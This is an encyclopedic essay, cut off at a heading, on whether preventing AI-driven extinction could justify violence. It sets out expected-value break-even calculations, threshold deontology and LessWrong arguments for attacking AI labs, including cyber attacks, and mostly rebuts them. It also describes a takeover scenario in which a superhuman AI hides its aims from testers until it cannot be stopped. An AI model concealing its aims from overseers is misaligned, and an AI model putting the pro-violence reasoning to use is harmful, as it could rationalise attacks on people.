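# Whether preventing human extinction could justify violence or its advocacy, and how AI-risk communities have argued about it

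## The question and the terms it turns on

Some researchers and activists believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill every human being. Their belief raises an extreme version of an old moral question, whether someone may use violence, or urge others to use it, to stop a project that might kill everyone. The same question would arise for an engineered plague. It drew wide attention in April 2026, after an attempted firebombing of the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI. Nearly everyone prominent in the communities that worry about extinction rejects both violence and its advocacy. They disagree about why, which matters because only some of their reasons would still hold if violence turned out to work.

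### Four questions in one

People who argue about this tend to run four questions together:

- Could private violence be right? Private violence is force against people or property by individuals or groups without legal authority.
- Could lawful force be right? Lawful force is force that states use or threaten under published rules that people can foresee and avoid.
- Could it be right to advocate either one, that is, to argue that others should commit it?
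- Should a forum host that advocacy?

A person's answer to one of these questions doesn't determine their answers to the others. A supporter of a treaty against dangerous AI accepts lawful force, because the treaty has to be enforced, but can consistently reject private violence. A philosopher might think that killing a tyrant is sometimes right and still condemn anyone who publishes a call to do it, because they cannot choose who acts on it. A strict pacifist may want a forum to leave a bad argument for violence in place so that others can answer it.

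Confusion between private violence and lawful force has caused a lot of trouble in this debate. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to argue that AI could cause extinction, proposed an international ban in *TIME* magazine and wrote that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Some opponents shortened this to a call for bombing datacenters, and some took it as disguised incitement to private attacks. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) replied that most people care about the difference between the two kinds of force. He argued that people who pay their taxes in a well-run state know that no police officer will shoot them over taxes, but they can't plan around a stranger with a firebomb. He conceded that laws can be bad and that not every country meets the ideal he described. A commenter on the essay objected that real states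 often use force capriciously. Under the definition above, an official's order is not enough to make capricious force lawful.

Advocating violence, for example by telling readers that they should attack somebody, is also different from asking whether violence could ever be right, as moral philosophers routinely do. Courts punish only a narrow band of advocacy as incitement, which in the United States means speech that is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. Forums have to decide for themselves whether to allow nearly everything short of incitement.

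None of the four answers bears on whether AI is dangerous. The belief that it is could be true even if it had ugly implications, and whether it has them is a separate question. Yudkowsky complains that some opponents conclude the belief must be false because it might justify violence.

### What counts as violence

In this debate, violence covers injuring or killing people, destroying property, and threatening to do either. Everyone agrees that physical injury counts, but philosophers of protest disagree about almost every other case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* shows. The political philosopher John Rawls understood violence as physical force that causes or is likely to cause injury. The difficulty, as the philosopher of law Joseph Raz pointed out, is that a legal strike by ambulance workers or a roadblock on an important highway may do more harm than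 minor vandalism.

They also disagree about whether destroying property is violence. Those who say it is see a person's property as an extension of the person, and they expect attacks on things to lead to attacks on people. Others treat property damage as a category of its own, neither violent nor nonviolent. Still others count small, symbolic damage as nonviolent, such as pacifists hammering on the nose cones of warheads.

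Sabotage fits awkwardly into any theory of protest because the saboteur mainly wants to stop or delay something, and only incidentally to say something about it. Some scholars classify as civil disobedience the cyber attacks in which the hacker collective Anonymous overwhelmed websites with traffic, but British law can treat serious disruption of an electronic system as terrorism if the attacker acts for a political or ideological cause and aims to influence the government or intimidate the public. A blockade can coerce without injuring anyone. Martin Luther King Jr. defended that sort of coercion after the Montgomery bus boycott, when he concluded that appeals to conscience needed "some form of constructive coercive power" behind them.

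Private violence therefore includes destroying a company's machines, even in an empty building. It excludes a peaceful sit-in at the company's door, which may be illegal but uses no force against anyone. Whether a cyber attack counts depends on its effects, since disabling a hospital does far more harm than taking a public website offline for an hour. A moral prohibition on killing the innocent does not rule out wrecking machinery, but the worry that violence discredits a movement applies to both killing and wrecking machinery.

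### Consequentialism, deontology and expected value

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its results. Deontology is the view that some acts, such as killing the innocent, are wrong even when they bring better results.

Suppose a woman has promised to drive a neighbour to the airport, but that morning she finds a slightly more useful way to spend the time. For a classic utilitarian, a consequentialist who counts only happiness, the promise does not matter in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* explains that, for a utilitarian, breaking a promise is wrong because of its effects on other people, such as the neighbour's distress. If breaking it would still make the world slightly happier overall, she ought to break it. The philosopher W. D. Ross thought this plainly mistaken, and a deontologist can object that giving her word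 obliges her to drive the neighbour even if she could put the morning to slightly better use.

Consequentialists and deontologists disagree more sharply about killing. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing one healthy patient and transplanting his organs. If the act has no other consequences, simple consequentialism requires the killing, while most deontologists forbid it. But consequentialists do not necessarily favour violence in practice. Many hold that people who try to calculate the results of each act make serious errors, and so do better by following ordinary moral rules. A consequentialist can condemn an assassination as firmly as anyone, on the ground that such acts nearly always turn out badly.

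Nobody knows the results of an act beforehand, which is where expected value comes in. To find it, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products:

EV(A) = Σ P(o given A) × V(o)

Here A is the act, o is each outcome that might follow, P is the outcome's probability if the person does A, and V is its value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella has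 an expected value of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

An argument from expected value is thus only as reliable as its numbers, and with extinction people dispute all of them. In the formula, P is the probability of an outcome *given the act*, so even a very high risk of extinction adds no expected value to an attack unless the attack would lower that risk.

### Why some people think AI could kill everyone

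Yudkowsky's version of the argument starts from the steady growth in what AI systems can do. Companies may soon build a system far more intelligent than any human, either through new research or because AI becomes good enough to design its own successors. Engineers build such a system by writing a comparatively small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system performs well, and they cannot tell from those numbers what it will do. Some methods of control that work on weaker systems would fail on a much stronger one, as engineering designs often do at a new scale. Engineers ordinarily find such faults by trial and error, but here they might not get a second try after the first serious failure. A system that can tell when people are testing it may conceal its aims until nobody can stop it, and it could then kill people anywhere on Earth.

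The argument has supporters inside the industry. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, spoke in Toronto in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He put the risk for the coming year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by takeover he meant that AI systems would run the world as humans do now, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one individual against the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, though that would still fall short of extinction. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, told prospective shareholders in October that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks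 to humanity". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Other experts reject the argument. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that an AI takeover is science fiction. According to the Korean news report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, his main reason was that AI advances gradually and in many separate fields, so no all-powerful system could appear suddenly. If that is right, engineers can still learn from their failures, and Yudkowsky's argument loses its most important step. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes a position in between. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepted that AI already does harm and carries many real risks,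 but dismissed extinction by 2030 as a fantasy that distracts from them.

### The communities

Much of the debate about violence has taken place on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for people interested in reasoning well and that became a main venue for arguments about AI risk. Many of the same people write on the Effective Altruism Forum, which serves a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. The movement's priorities include AI, global poverty and animal welfare. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name, spent years on the technical problem of controlling a superhuman AI and now campaigns for an international ban on building one. Under its draft treaty, governments would gather the specialised chips that large AI systems need into a limited number of datacenters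 and allow their use only under international supervision.

PauseAI and Stop AI are protest groups that officially reject violence but disagree about breaking the law. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) traces their history. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, in May 2023 to halt the development of what the group calls "dangerous frontier AI". It has many local chapters and a separate American organisation, PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore. Its largest funder is the Future of Life Institute, whose open letter of March 2023 inspired the group's name. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started Stop AI in 2024 after a quarrel over tactics. They wanted illegal civil disobedience, which PauseAI ruled out, and Elmore expelled them. Stop AI works mainly in San Francisco. It removed both founders in 2025 and had five co-leaders in April 2026.

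No single body governs the AI-risk communities. A moderator can ban a user from one forum, and an organiser can expel a volunteer, but the person removed can still believe that AI might kill everyone.

### The main positions

The argument for violence usually starts from expected value. With every human life at stake, even a small cut in the risk would seem to outweigh harm to a few people. Deontologists reply that nobody may kill the innocent to bring about a better outcome, though threshold deontologists allow it when enough is at stake. Others start from self-defence and ask whether people who knowingly endanger everyone have lost their right not to be harmed. Opponents who argue from consequences accept the stakes but deny that an attack would lower the risk, since rival companies would carry on and the public would turn against the attacker's cause. Yudkowsky adds that only lawful force,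 applied reliably and uniformly everywhere, could prevent extinction.

People also disagree about what speech is acceptable. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young and anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. Yudkowsky answers that a society cannot let one unstable listener's possible reaction determine what everyone else may say about a danger this large. Some people want forums to delete open calls to violence on sight, while others would rather leave them up with a rebuttal.

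## The argument that preventing extinction could justify violence

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Human extinction would be far worse than any ordinary harm, including the deaths of a few people.
2. There is a substantial chance that AI will cause it.
3. Violence against the people or companies that build AI would lower that chance.
4. No milder means would lower it as much.
5. People ought to do whatever has the best expected result.

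It follows that somebody ought to commit violence. This is stronger than the claim that violence is sometimes excusable, because premise 5 makes the best available act a duty. The argument in principle covers lawful force too, but the controversy is about private violence.

Premise 4 is easy to overlook. If a petition and a firebombing would each cut the risk by the same amount, the petition has the better expected result because it hurts nobody. The argument therefore works only if violence would achieve something that campaigning, research and lobbying cannot.

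### The break-even point

The premises do not say how far the risk has to fall before the fall outweighs a killing. Suppose that an attack would certainly kill k people and would lower the probability of extinction by Δ, and that extinction would kill N people. If only deaths matter, the attack has the better expected result when

Δ × N > k, or equivalently Δ > k / N.

About 8 billion people are alive today. An attack that kills one person therefore breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 8 billion, which is one eighty-millionth of a percentage point. For an attack that kills ten people, the figure is 1 in 800 million. Somebody who thought that such an attack would cut the risk from 10% to 9.999% would calculate that it saves 80,000 lives on average, at a cost of ten. (The exact threshold is lower still, because the victims might have died in the extinction anyway.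 If the risk is 50%, one death breaks even at about 1 in 16 billion.)

The same calculation counts against an attack that raises the risk of extinction. An act that increases that risk by 1 in 8 billion does as much expected harm as killing someone, even if the attacker only burns down an empty building. Nobody can estimate the probability of extinction to within a percentage point, and this increase is an eighty-millionth of a percentage point. In practice, then, the argument depends almost entirely on whether an attack would lower or raise the risk, and premise 3 is only an assertion that it would lower it.

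### Counting future generations

The threshold falls much further if people who do not exist yet also count. Total utilitarians, who want the sum of well-being across all lives to be as large as possible, regard every happy life that never begins as a loss. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated how many such lives there could be. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars and supposed that each could support 10¹⁰ people, for a total of 10²³ people alive at once. He estimated that computers running human minds could support many more, roughly 10³⁸ lives per century.

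Bostrom repeated the calculation in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), using a more cautious figure of 10¹⁶ lives that left out space settlement and digital minds. Even with this figure, Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. Bostrom uses "existential risk" to mean the risk of extinction or of any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

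| Lives counted | Number | Fall in risk that outweighs one death |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 × 10⁹ | 1 in 8 billion |
| Bostrom's cautious figure of 2013 | 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One generation of biological humans across the supercluster | 10²³ | 1 in 10²³ |
| One century of digital minds across the supercluster | 10³⁸ | 1 in 10³⁸ |

In 2003, Bostrom was writing about whether utilitarians should want technology to advance quickly or safely, not about violence. He argued that safety matters far more because galaxies last for billions of years, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

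The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that estimates of this kind are inflated, partly because preventing extinction this century does not guarantee survival in later ones. Suppose each later century has ten billion people and a 10% risk of extinction. Humanity would then last nine more centuries on average, and the expected future would hold about 90 billion people. One death would break even if it reduced the risk of extinction by around 1 in 100 billion. Counting future people would then lower the threshold by a factor of about twelve, whereas the figure of 10¹⁶ lowers it by a factor of more than a million.

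The argument for violence depends little on these enormous numbers. Even counting only the eight billion people alive today, any reduction in extinction risk that an attacker could plausibly claim to cause would save more lives in expectation than the few lost in an attack. The larger numbers add a reason to act on chances of success so small that nobody would otherwise consider them.

### How bad extinction would be

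Philosophers have long disagreed about whether to count future people at all. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Survivors of the first war could rebuild, whereas the second would prevent everything people might have gone on to do.

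In the terms of *How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?* (Kellis and Torres, 2025), Parfit holds a further-loss view. On such views, extinction is bad because of both the deaths and the future it prevents. On an equivalence view, it is exactly as bad as the suffering and death involved in going extinct. Kellis and Torres illustrate the difference with two imaginary worlds. World A has 11 billion people and World B has 10 billion, and the same catastrophe kills 10 billion in each, leaving a billion survivors in World A and none in World B. Further-loss theorists think the catastrophe in World B is far worse, while equivalence theorists think the two are equally bad.

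Equivalence views usually rest on the idea that an event can be bad only if it is bad for some actual person. Nobody would exist to suffer from humanity's absence. If everyone freely decided not to have children, an equivalence theorist would see nothing wrong with the extinction that followed, but a total utilitarian might see an immense loss.

This disagreement affects premise 1. Further-loss views raise the stakes in it, perhaps astronomically. On equivalence views, the premise is still true, since 8 billion deaths are worse than any ordinary harm, but the break-even point stays at 1 in 8 billion and extinction has no special status. The case for using violence to prevent a plague that would kill all but a few million people would then be almost as strong as the case for using it to prevent one that would kill everyone.

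Equivalence views also make it harder to show that preventing extinction is the best thing a person could do. Bostrom calculated that, for someone who cares only about existing people and expects them to live ordinary lifespans, sudden extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each life. He thought this a huge disaster, but roughly comparable with world poverty, hunger and disease. A utilitarian who holds such a view has to compare an attack on an AI company with everything else they might do, including work unrelated to AI.

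A few people, including some philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists, deny premise 1 because they think it would be better if humanity did not exist. Most of them still oppose killing anyone to bring that about.

### Fanaticism

Someone who admits that an attack would almost certainly achieve nothing can still reach the argument's conclusion if enough is at stake. Decision theorists call the principle behind this reasoning fanaticism, a technical term that does not refer to temperament. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines it as the claim that for any finite value v and any probability ε above zero, there is some finite value V so large that a chance ε of getting V is better than getting v for certain. Anyone who ranks options by expected value and puts no upper limit on value has to accept this, because any V greater than v / ε is large enough.

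Wilkinson describes a donor choosing between two charities for a $2,000 gift. One would spend the money on bednets and certainly save one person from malaria. The other does speculative physics research, which has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

Most people find that absurd, and *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) shows that Bostrom's numbers lead to an even more extreme conclusion. They imply that cutting existential risk by one part in a trillion trillion is better than saving a hundred thousand people directly, even though choosing the risk reduction would let those people die and almost certainly achieve nothing. An attacker could use the same reasoning to defend a massacre that had almost no chance of preventing extinction.

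Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. Jurors, for example, are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. The alternatives to fanaticism also have problems, which Beckstead and Thomas (2023) illustrate with a story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 trades the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

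Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of uncertain prospects has at least one of three implications. The first is that the last ticket in this story is better than the first ticket, which they call recklessness and which is nearly the same as fanaticism. The second is that at some point no prize, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in probability. The third is that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

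Wilkinson's strongest argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley. Someone who rejects fanaticism may have to prefer a long-shot gamble to a sure thing merely because they are unsure how well life went there thousands of years ago, even though they know they would stop preferring the gamble whatever historians found out. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism. Russell is unpersuaded, because the general principle that makes this pattern look irrational is also inconsistent with fanaticism. A narrower version of the principle does support fanaticism, and Russell does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) that people can reasonably set decision theory aside when it leads to paradox or bad results.

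It isn't clear that the case for violence depends much on whether fanaticism is true. Fanaticism is a claim about which prospects are better, and it implies what people ought to do only when combined with premise 5. Beckstead and Thomas think that people often ought to choose the best prospect, but do not commit to the view that they always should. A fanatic must also give enormous weight to the tiny chance that an attack would cause the extinction it was meant to prevent. Rejecting fanaticism does not refute someone who believes that an attack would cut the risk by a whole percentage point, because that person is not relying on a tiny probability. Their estimate may still be badly mistaken.

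### Why violence is taboo on LessWrong

One LessWrong user asked why violence against AI labs was a taboo subject on the forum. The user wrote that Yudkowsky and people who agree with him dislike the suggestion that their rhetoric hints at violence, but that violence seems to follow from their beliefs. The user was referring to any serious effort to disrupt AI progress, including coordinated cyber attacks. The user denied calling for violence, but thought people who expect extinction seemed inconsistent in refusing even to discuss it.

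One commenter compared people worried about AI risk with ethical vegans, whose beliefs about animals might seem to imply attacks on farms, and asked why the answer should differ between the two groups. Another thought the argument for violence was coherent but had never heard anyone make it sincerely, and had only heard people say that somebody else's views implied it. The thread's opening post does this, as does much of the later debate, in which critics often use the argument to discredit belief in AI risk. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Beyond Misuse* reports that prosecutors have since charged a man over the April 2026 attack on Altman's home, and that investigators recovered writings in which he allegedly warned of extinction. Such a warning expresses at most premise 2 of the argument.

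When commenters objected that violence would not stop AI, the user answered that it would only have to slow the labs down. The user argued that international agreements take time, so an attack that delayed the labs could help if such agreements had any chance of success. Another commenter guessed that even a very successful cyber attack might delay the labs by a week, and would set diplomacy back by years.

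The delay claim makes premise 3 easier to satisfy, but it assumes that people will use the extra time well. It is also in tension with premise 4, because if a treaty could work, a milder means exists. Violence would then have to improve the treaty's prospects. Suppose governments have a 20% chance of agreeing in time, an extra week would add a tenth of a percentage point, and anger over the attack would subtract one point. The attack would then make a treaty less likely, even if it delayed the labs exactly as planned.

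The harm of delay itself depends on whose welfare counts. For a total utilitarian, Bostrom's figures make a few years' delay in the benefits of new technology trivial compared with any real reduction in existential risk. Someone who cares only about existing people has to weigh that reduction against the deaths from old age that faster progress might have prevented.

### Which premises opponents deny

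Sceptics such as LeCun reject premise 2, while people who fear extinction mostly dispute premise 3. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues that violence would raise the risk, partly because it would draw safety advocates into a physical contest that they would quickly lose to states and corporations. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky also rejects premise 4 because he thinks law could achieve what private attacks cannot.

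Some of these opponents would concede the argument in an imaginary case. One participant in the LessWrong discussion granted that if humanity would certainly die out without a violent act, and the act would probably prevent this, there would be a strong reason to commit it. But the commenter thought such certainty extremely unlikely in reality, and warned that anyone who felt it was probably mistaken. Deontologists who make no exception for high stakes deny premise 5, so they can reject murder even in the imaginary case, without working out how it would affect the risk of extinction.

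## Rules against killing, and whether they give way when everyone could die

Absolutists are deontologists who allow no exceptions to rules such as the one against killing innocent people. Many other deontologists allow exceptions when enough is at stake, and extinction would put more lives at stake than anything else.

### The case for absolutism

Immanuel Kant endorsed the proverb *fiat iustitia, pereat mundus*, "do justice though the world perish". He was not thinking of human extinction, and in his German paraphrase only the world's rogues perish. But anyone who takes the proverb literally must accept that killing one innocent person would be wrong even if it saved everybody else. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that a truly moral person would not even consider such a killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes her position to impatience with the question.

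A better argument for absolutism starts from the fact that people are separate. Someone who has a bad tooth pulled bears the pain and also gets the benefit of avoiding worse pain later. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that a larger gain to others doesn't justify a loss to one member of society in the same way, because society is not a person who gets the benefit. If a surgeon kills one patient to save five, the benefit goes entirely to people other than the one who dies. Nozick concluded that morality places "side constraints" on what people may do to one another, however good their goals.

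The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* points out that a utilitarian need not imagine society as one big person, and can say that losses are worth minimising whoever bears them. Nozick therefore needs the stronger claim that a gain can make up for a loss only within a single life. He also needs to show that imposing the loss wrongs the victim, not just that the victim has no duty to volunteer.

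If those claims are true, they stay true as the numbers grow. Eight billion survivors cannot compensate a murdered person any more than five can. Saying that AI companies would kill far more people does not help an attacker either, because on Nozick's view a person may not kill one innocent person even to stop someone else from murdering three. Critics find this paradoxical, since a rule against murder then leads to more murders. Deontologists usually answer that the rule limits what each person may do themselves and does not give them the goal of minimising murder.

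### Whom the rule protects

Deontologists disagree about what makes killing wrong, and this affects who is protected. Some think the core wrong is using a person as a means, and they test for it by asking whether the plan would have worked if the victim had never existed. The surgeon's plan fails this test because it requires the victim's organs, and so does killing a bystander to frighten an AI company. Killing an engineer to stop the engineer's work passes, since the work would also not get done if the engineer had never existed. Deontologists who rely only on this test need another reason to condemn that killing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they usually appeal to its consequences. Those who focus on what the killer intends or causes can directly condemn killing the bystander, and also killing the engineer unless the engineer has lost the right not to be harmed.

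The case is more complicated if extinction is otherwise certain, because the victim would die anyway. Suppose a tyrant will shoot everyone in a village unless the villagers hand over one of them to be killed. Some deontologists permit this because it only hastens that person's death, but those who object to using people as a means still forbid it. Everyone would be in the villagers' position if extinction were certain, but if the risk were 10%, a person killed to prevent it would otherwise have had a 90% chance of surviving.

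*The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* discusses another puzzle, from a paper by Kowalczyk, in which three people are shut in suitcases, one above a railway track and two on it. Pushing the top suitcase off would kill the person inside and save the other two. Nobody knows who is where, so pushing lowers each person's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3, and all three would vote for it. Some deontologists accept the killing for that reason. Their reasoning does not apply to an attack on a known person, whose chance of survival would fall to almost none and who would vote against it.

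### Threshold deontology

In a footnote, Nozick left open whether side constraints are absolute or whether people may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and said that he hoped largely to avoid the question. The legal scholar Charles Fried wrote in 1978 that absolutism seems fanatical when killing one innocent person might save a whole nation. In *Heaven*, a later essay on torture, he called it disturbing that he had written this.

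The legal philosopher Michael Moore developed the idea into a theory in 1989. As Larry Alexander summarises it in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), nobody may kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but doing so becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory, if enough lives are at risk. Averting horrors also counts for more than making comfortable people better off, so eight billion deaths would probably count for more than the loss of as many happy lives that never begin.

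Moore compares the threshold to the top of a dam. Water can keep rising behind the dam, but none spills over until it reaches the top. Some threshold deontologists set a higher threshold for worse wrongs. Samantha Brennan, for instance, thinks much less has to be at stake to justify punching someone in the nose than killing them. On this view, wrecking machines in an empty building would need less justification than killing an engineer, though the wrecking would still have to do some good.

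Alexander objects that any threshold is arbitrary. Why should it be 1,000 lives rather than 900 or 2,000? A fixed number also gives strange results just below it. If the threshold is 1,000 and 999 people are in danger, killing one innocent person to save them is forbidden. But if someone drags one more person into danger, the killing becomes permissible and saves all 1,000.

Anthony Ellis has a related objection, which Cook discusses in a thesis for Arizona State University. In the example, terrorists will blow up a plane carrying 400 people unless somebody commits a murder. A threshold deontologist would forbid the murder if it saved one person and would probably allow it if it saved 400, so the murder must become right at some number in between. Ellis argues that no such number could be justified, because the wrongness of murder and the badness of deaths can't be measured on a common scale.

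Cook replaces the line with a range. For example, the murder is forbidden if it would save fewer than 50 people, permissible but not required if it would save 50 to 100, and required if it would save more than 100. Cook thinks this matches people's intuitions, which are firm at the extremes and unclear in the middle. Even a required killing remains wrong to some extent, so the killer may owe regret and reparations. The range still has two boundaries, and people's intuitions about where they lie will differ.

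Moore replies in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) that the threshold is part of deontology rather than something added to it. He argues that the more stringent obligation always takes priority. Below the threshold, that is the duty not to kill, and above it, the duty to prevent the catastrophe. This account explains why there is a threshold, but it doesn't determine where the threshold is.

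None of these replies really deals with the 1,000th person. A threshold deontologist could add that nobody may endanger someone to make a killing permissible, but the theory still permits the killing once that person is in danger.

If extinction were certain and a killing would certainly prevent it, the exact threshold for overriding the rule against killing would hardly matter, because eight billion deaths exceed any plausible figure. The threshold matters much more when extinction is only possible.

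### Does a 1% chance of extinction reach the threshold?

One way to handle uncertainty is to discount. Multiply the number of lives at stake, N, by the amount by which the act would lower the probability of losing them, Δ, and compare the product with the threshold, T. The act reaches the threshold when

Δ × N > T, or equivalently Δ > T / N.

If the threshold for killing one innocent person is a million lives, an attack that kills one person has to cut the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. That is a million times the consequentialist's break-even point of 1 in 8 billion, but still only 0.0125 percentage points. An act that removed a 1% risk of extinction would save 80 million lives on average, far more than the threshold requires.

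The alternative is to require that the catastrophe be almost certain to happen without the act, and that the act be almost certain to prevent it. A 1% risk then can't justify the act, however many people it threatens. The table uses a threshold of a million lives and counts any probability above 90% as nearly certain.

| Situation | Lives saved on average | Discounting | Near-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
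| Extinction is certain and the act would prevent it | 8 billion | Permits | Permits |
| The risk of extinction is 50% and the act would remove it | 4 billion | Permits | Forbids |
| The risk of extinction is 1% and the act would remove it | 80 million | Permits | Forbids |
| A city of 2 million faces certain destruction and the act would prevent it | 2 million | Permits | Permits |
| The risk of extinction is 10% and the act would cut it to 9.999% | 80,000 | Forbids | Forbids |

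Both rules have serious problems. The near-certainty rule permits killing to save one city but forbids killing to remove a 50% risk of extinction, even though removing that risk would save 2,000 times as many lives on average. It can also fail to cover small risks that accumulate. A 1% annual risk of extinction becomes a 63% risk over a century.

Discounting by probability, on the other hand, makes the rule against killing easy to set aside. Anyone who thinks an attack would cut the risk of extinction by 0.02 percentage points can claim to have reached a threshold of a million lives, and nobody can measure effects that small. If the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's cautious estimate count in full, cutting the risk by 1 in 10 billion is enough.

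Threshold deontology does not specify which rule to use. Its standard examples, such as the hidden nuclear bomb that only torture can reveal, stipulate what will happen. Alexander, though, favours a form of discounting when judging how culpable a risky act is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this discounting gives good results less weight if they might not occur, and also if they might come about only through using someone.

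The most defensible position is probably to discount and also to demand strong evidence that the killing would help. This could permit killing to stop a well-understood danger with a known remedy, such as an asteroid whose path astronomers can calculate. It would rule out an attack on an AI company, because nobody has evidence that such an attack would lower the risk at all. The demand for strong evidence comes from a judgement about how easily people deceive themselves, not from the threshold.

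### Supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer argued that a country may deliberately kill enemy civilians only in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, worse than an ordinary defeat.

Walzer's main case is the British bombing of German cities in the Second World War. He thought bombing civilians might have been justified in 1940 and 1941, when a Nazi victory seemed close and Britain had almost no other weapon that could reach Germany. That justification was disappearing by the time the Soviet Union and the United States were both fighting Germany, and Walzer condemned the heaviest raids, which came later. Even the early raids are an awkward example because they achieved so little. A British study of August 1941 found that only about a third of the crews who reported attacking their target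 had come within five miles of it.

Philosophers disagree about whether breaking the rule in such an emergency can be right. Bellamy's *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* describes Brian Orend's view that such an emergency is a moral tragedy, in which every option is seriously wrong. Cook instead holds that killing beyond the threshold is right overall, though something about it remains wrong.

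Extinction is a danger of an unusual and horrifying kind. It is harder to say whether it is imminent, because Walzer's condition concerns how soon a danger will arrive, and people who worry about AI also disagree about whether it will arrive at all. A takeover with a 10% chance of happening within a year would be near in time but unlikely. Britain in 1940 also had few other ways to fight, whereas people who fear AI can still campaign for a treaty.

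### Coady's challenge

Walzer condemned terrorism without exception. In *Terrorism, Morality, and Supreme Emergency*, C. A. J. Coady (2004) asked why, if a state may kill civilians in a supreme emergency, a group without a state may not. A persecuted people could face a danger as grave and as imminent as the one Britain faced. Walzer understood terrorism as the random killing of civilians for a political goal, which also seems to describe the raids he was willing to excuse.

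Coady would rather give up the exemption than extend it, and condemns terrorism outright. In *Terrorism, Supreme Emergency and Killing the Innocent* (2009), Anne Schwenkenbecher argues instead that the exemption can cover terrorism against innocent people. The philosopher Igor Primoratz seeks a middle position. He finds Walzer's version too vague and proposes a much stricter one, under which deliberately killing civilians is almost absolutely wrong and only a "moral disaster" could justify it.

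Walzer bases his own defence on the value of political communities. He thought individuals may not kill innocent people to save themselves, but leaders may have to when their whole community's survival is at stake. This does not clearly exclude stateless groups, which can also be communities with leaders. *Contemporary Terrorist Organizations and the Threat to Michael Walzer's Defense* (2009), a Texas A&M thesis, argues that Walzer's reasoning is broad enough for terrorists to adopt.

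The value of communities does not rule out attacking an AI company, since extinction would destroy all communities. Authority distinguishes the cases better. Churchill's government answered to a parliament that could remove it, and a persecuted people may have leaders whom it recognises, but a lone attacker who claims to act for humanity has no mandate from anyone. That is a strong reason to deny individuals the exemption, but it would not rule out the same killing by a government.

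### What longtermist philosophers say

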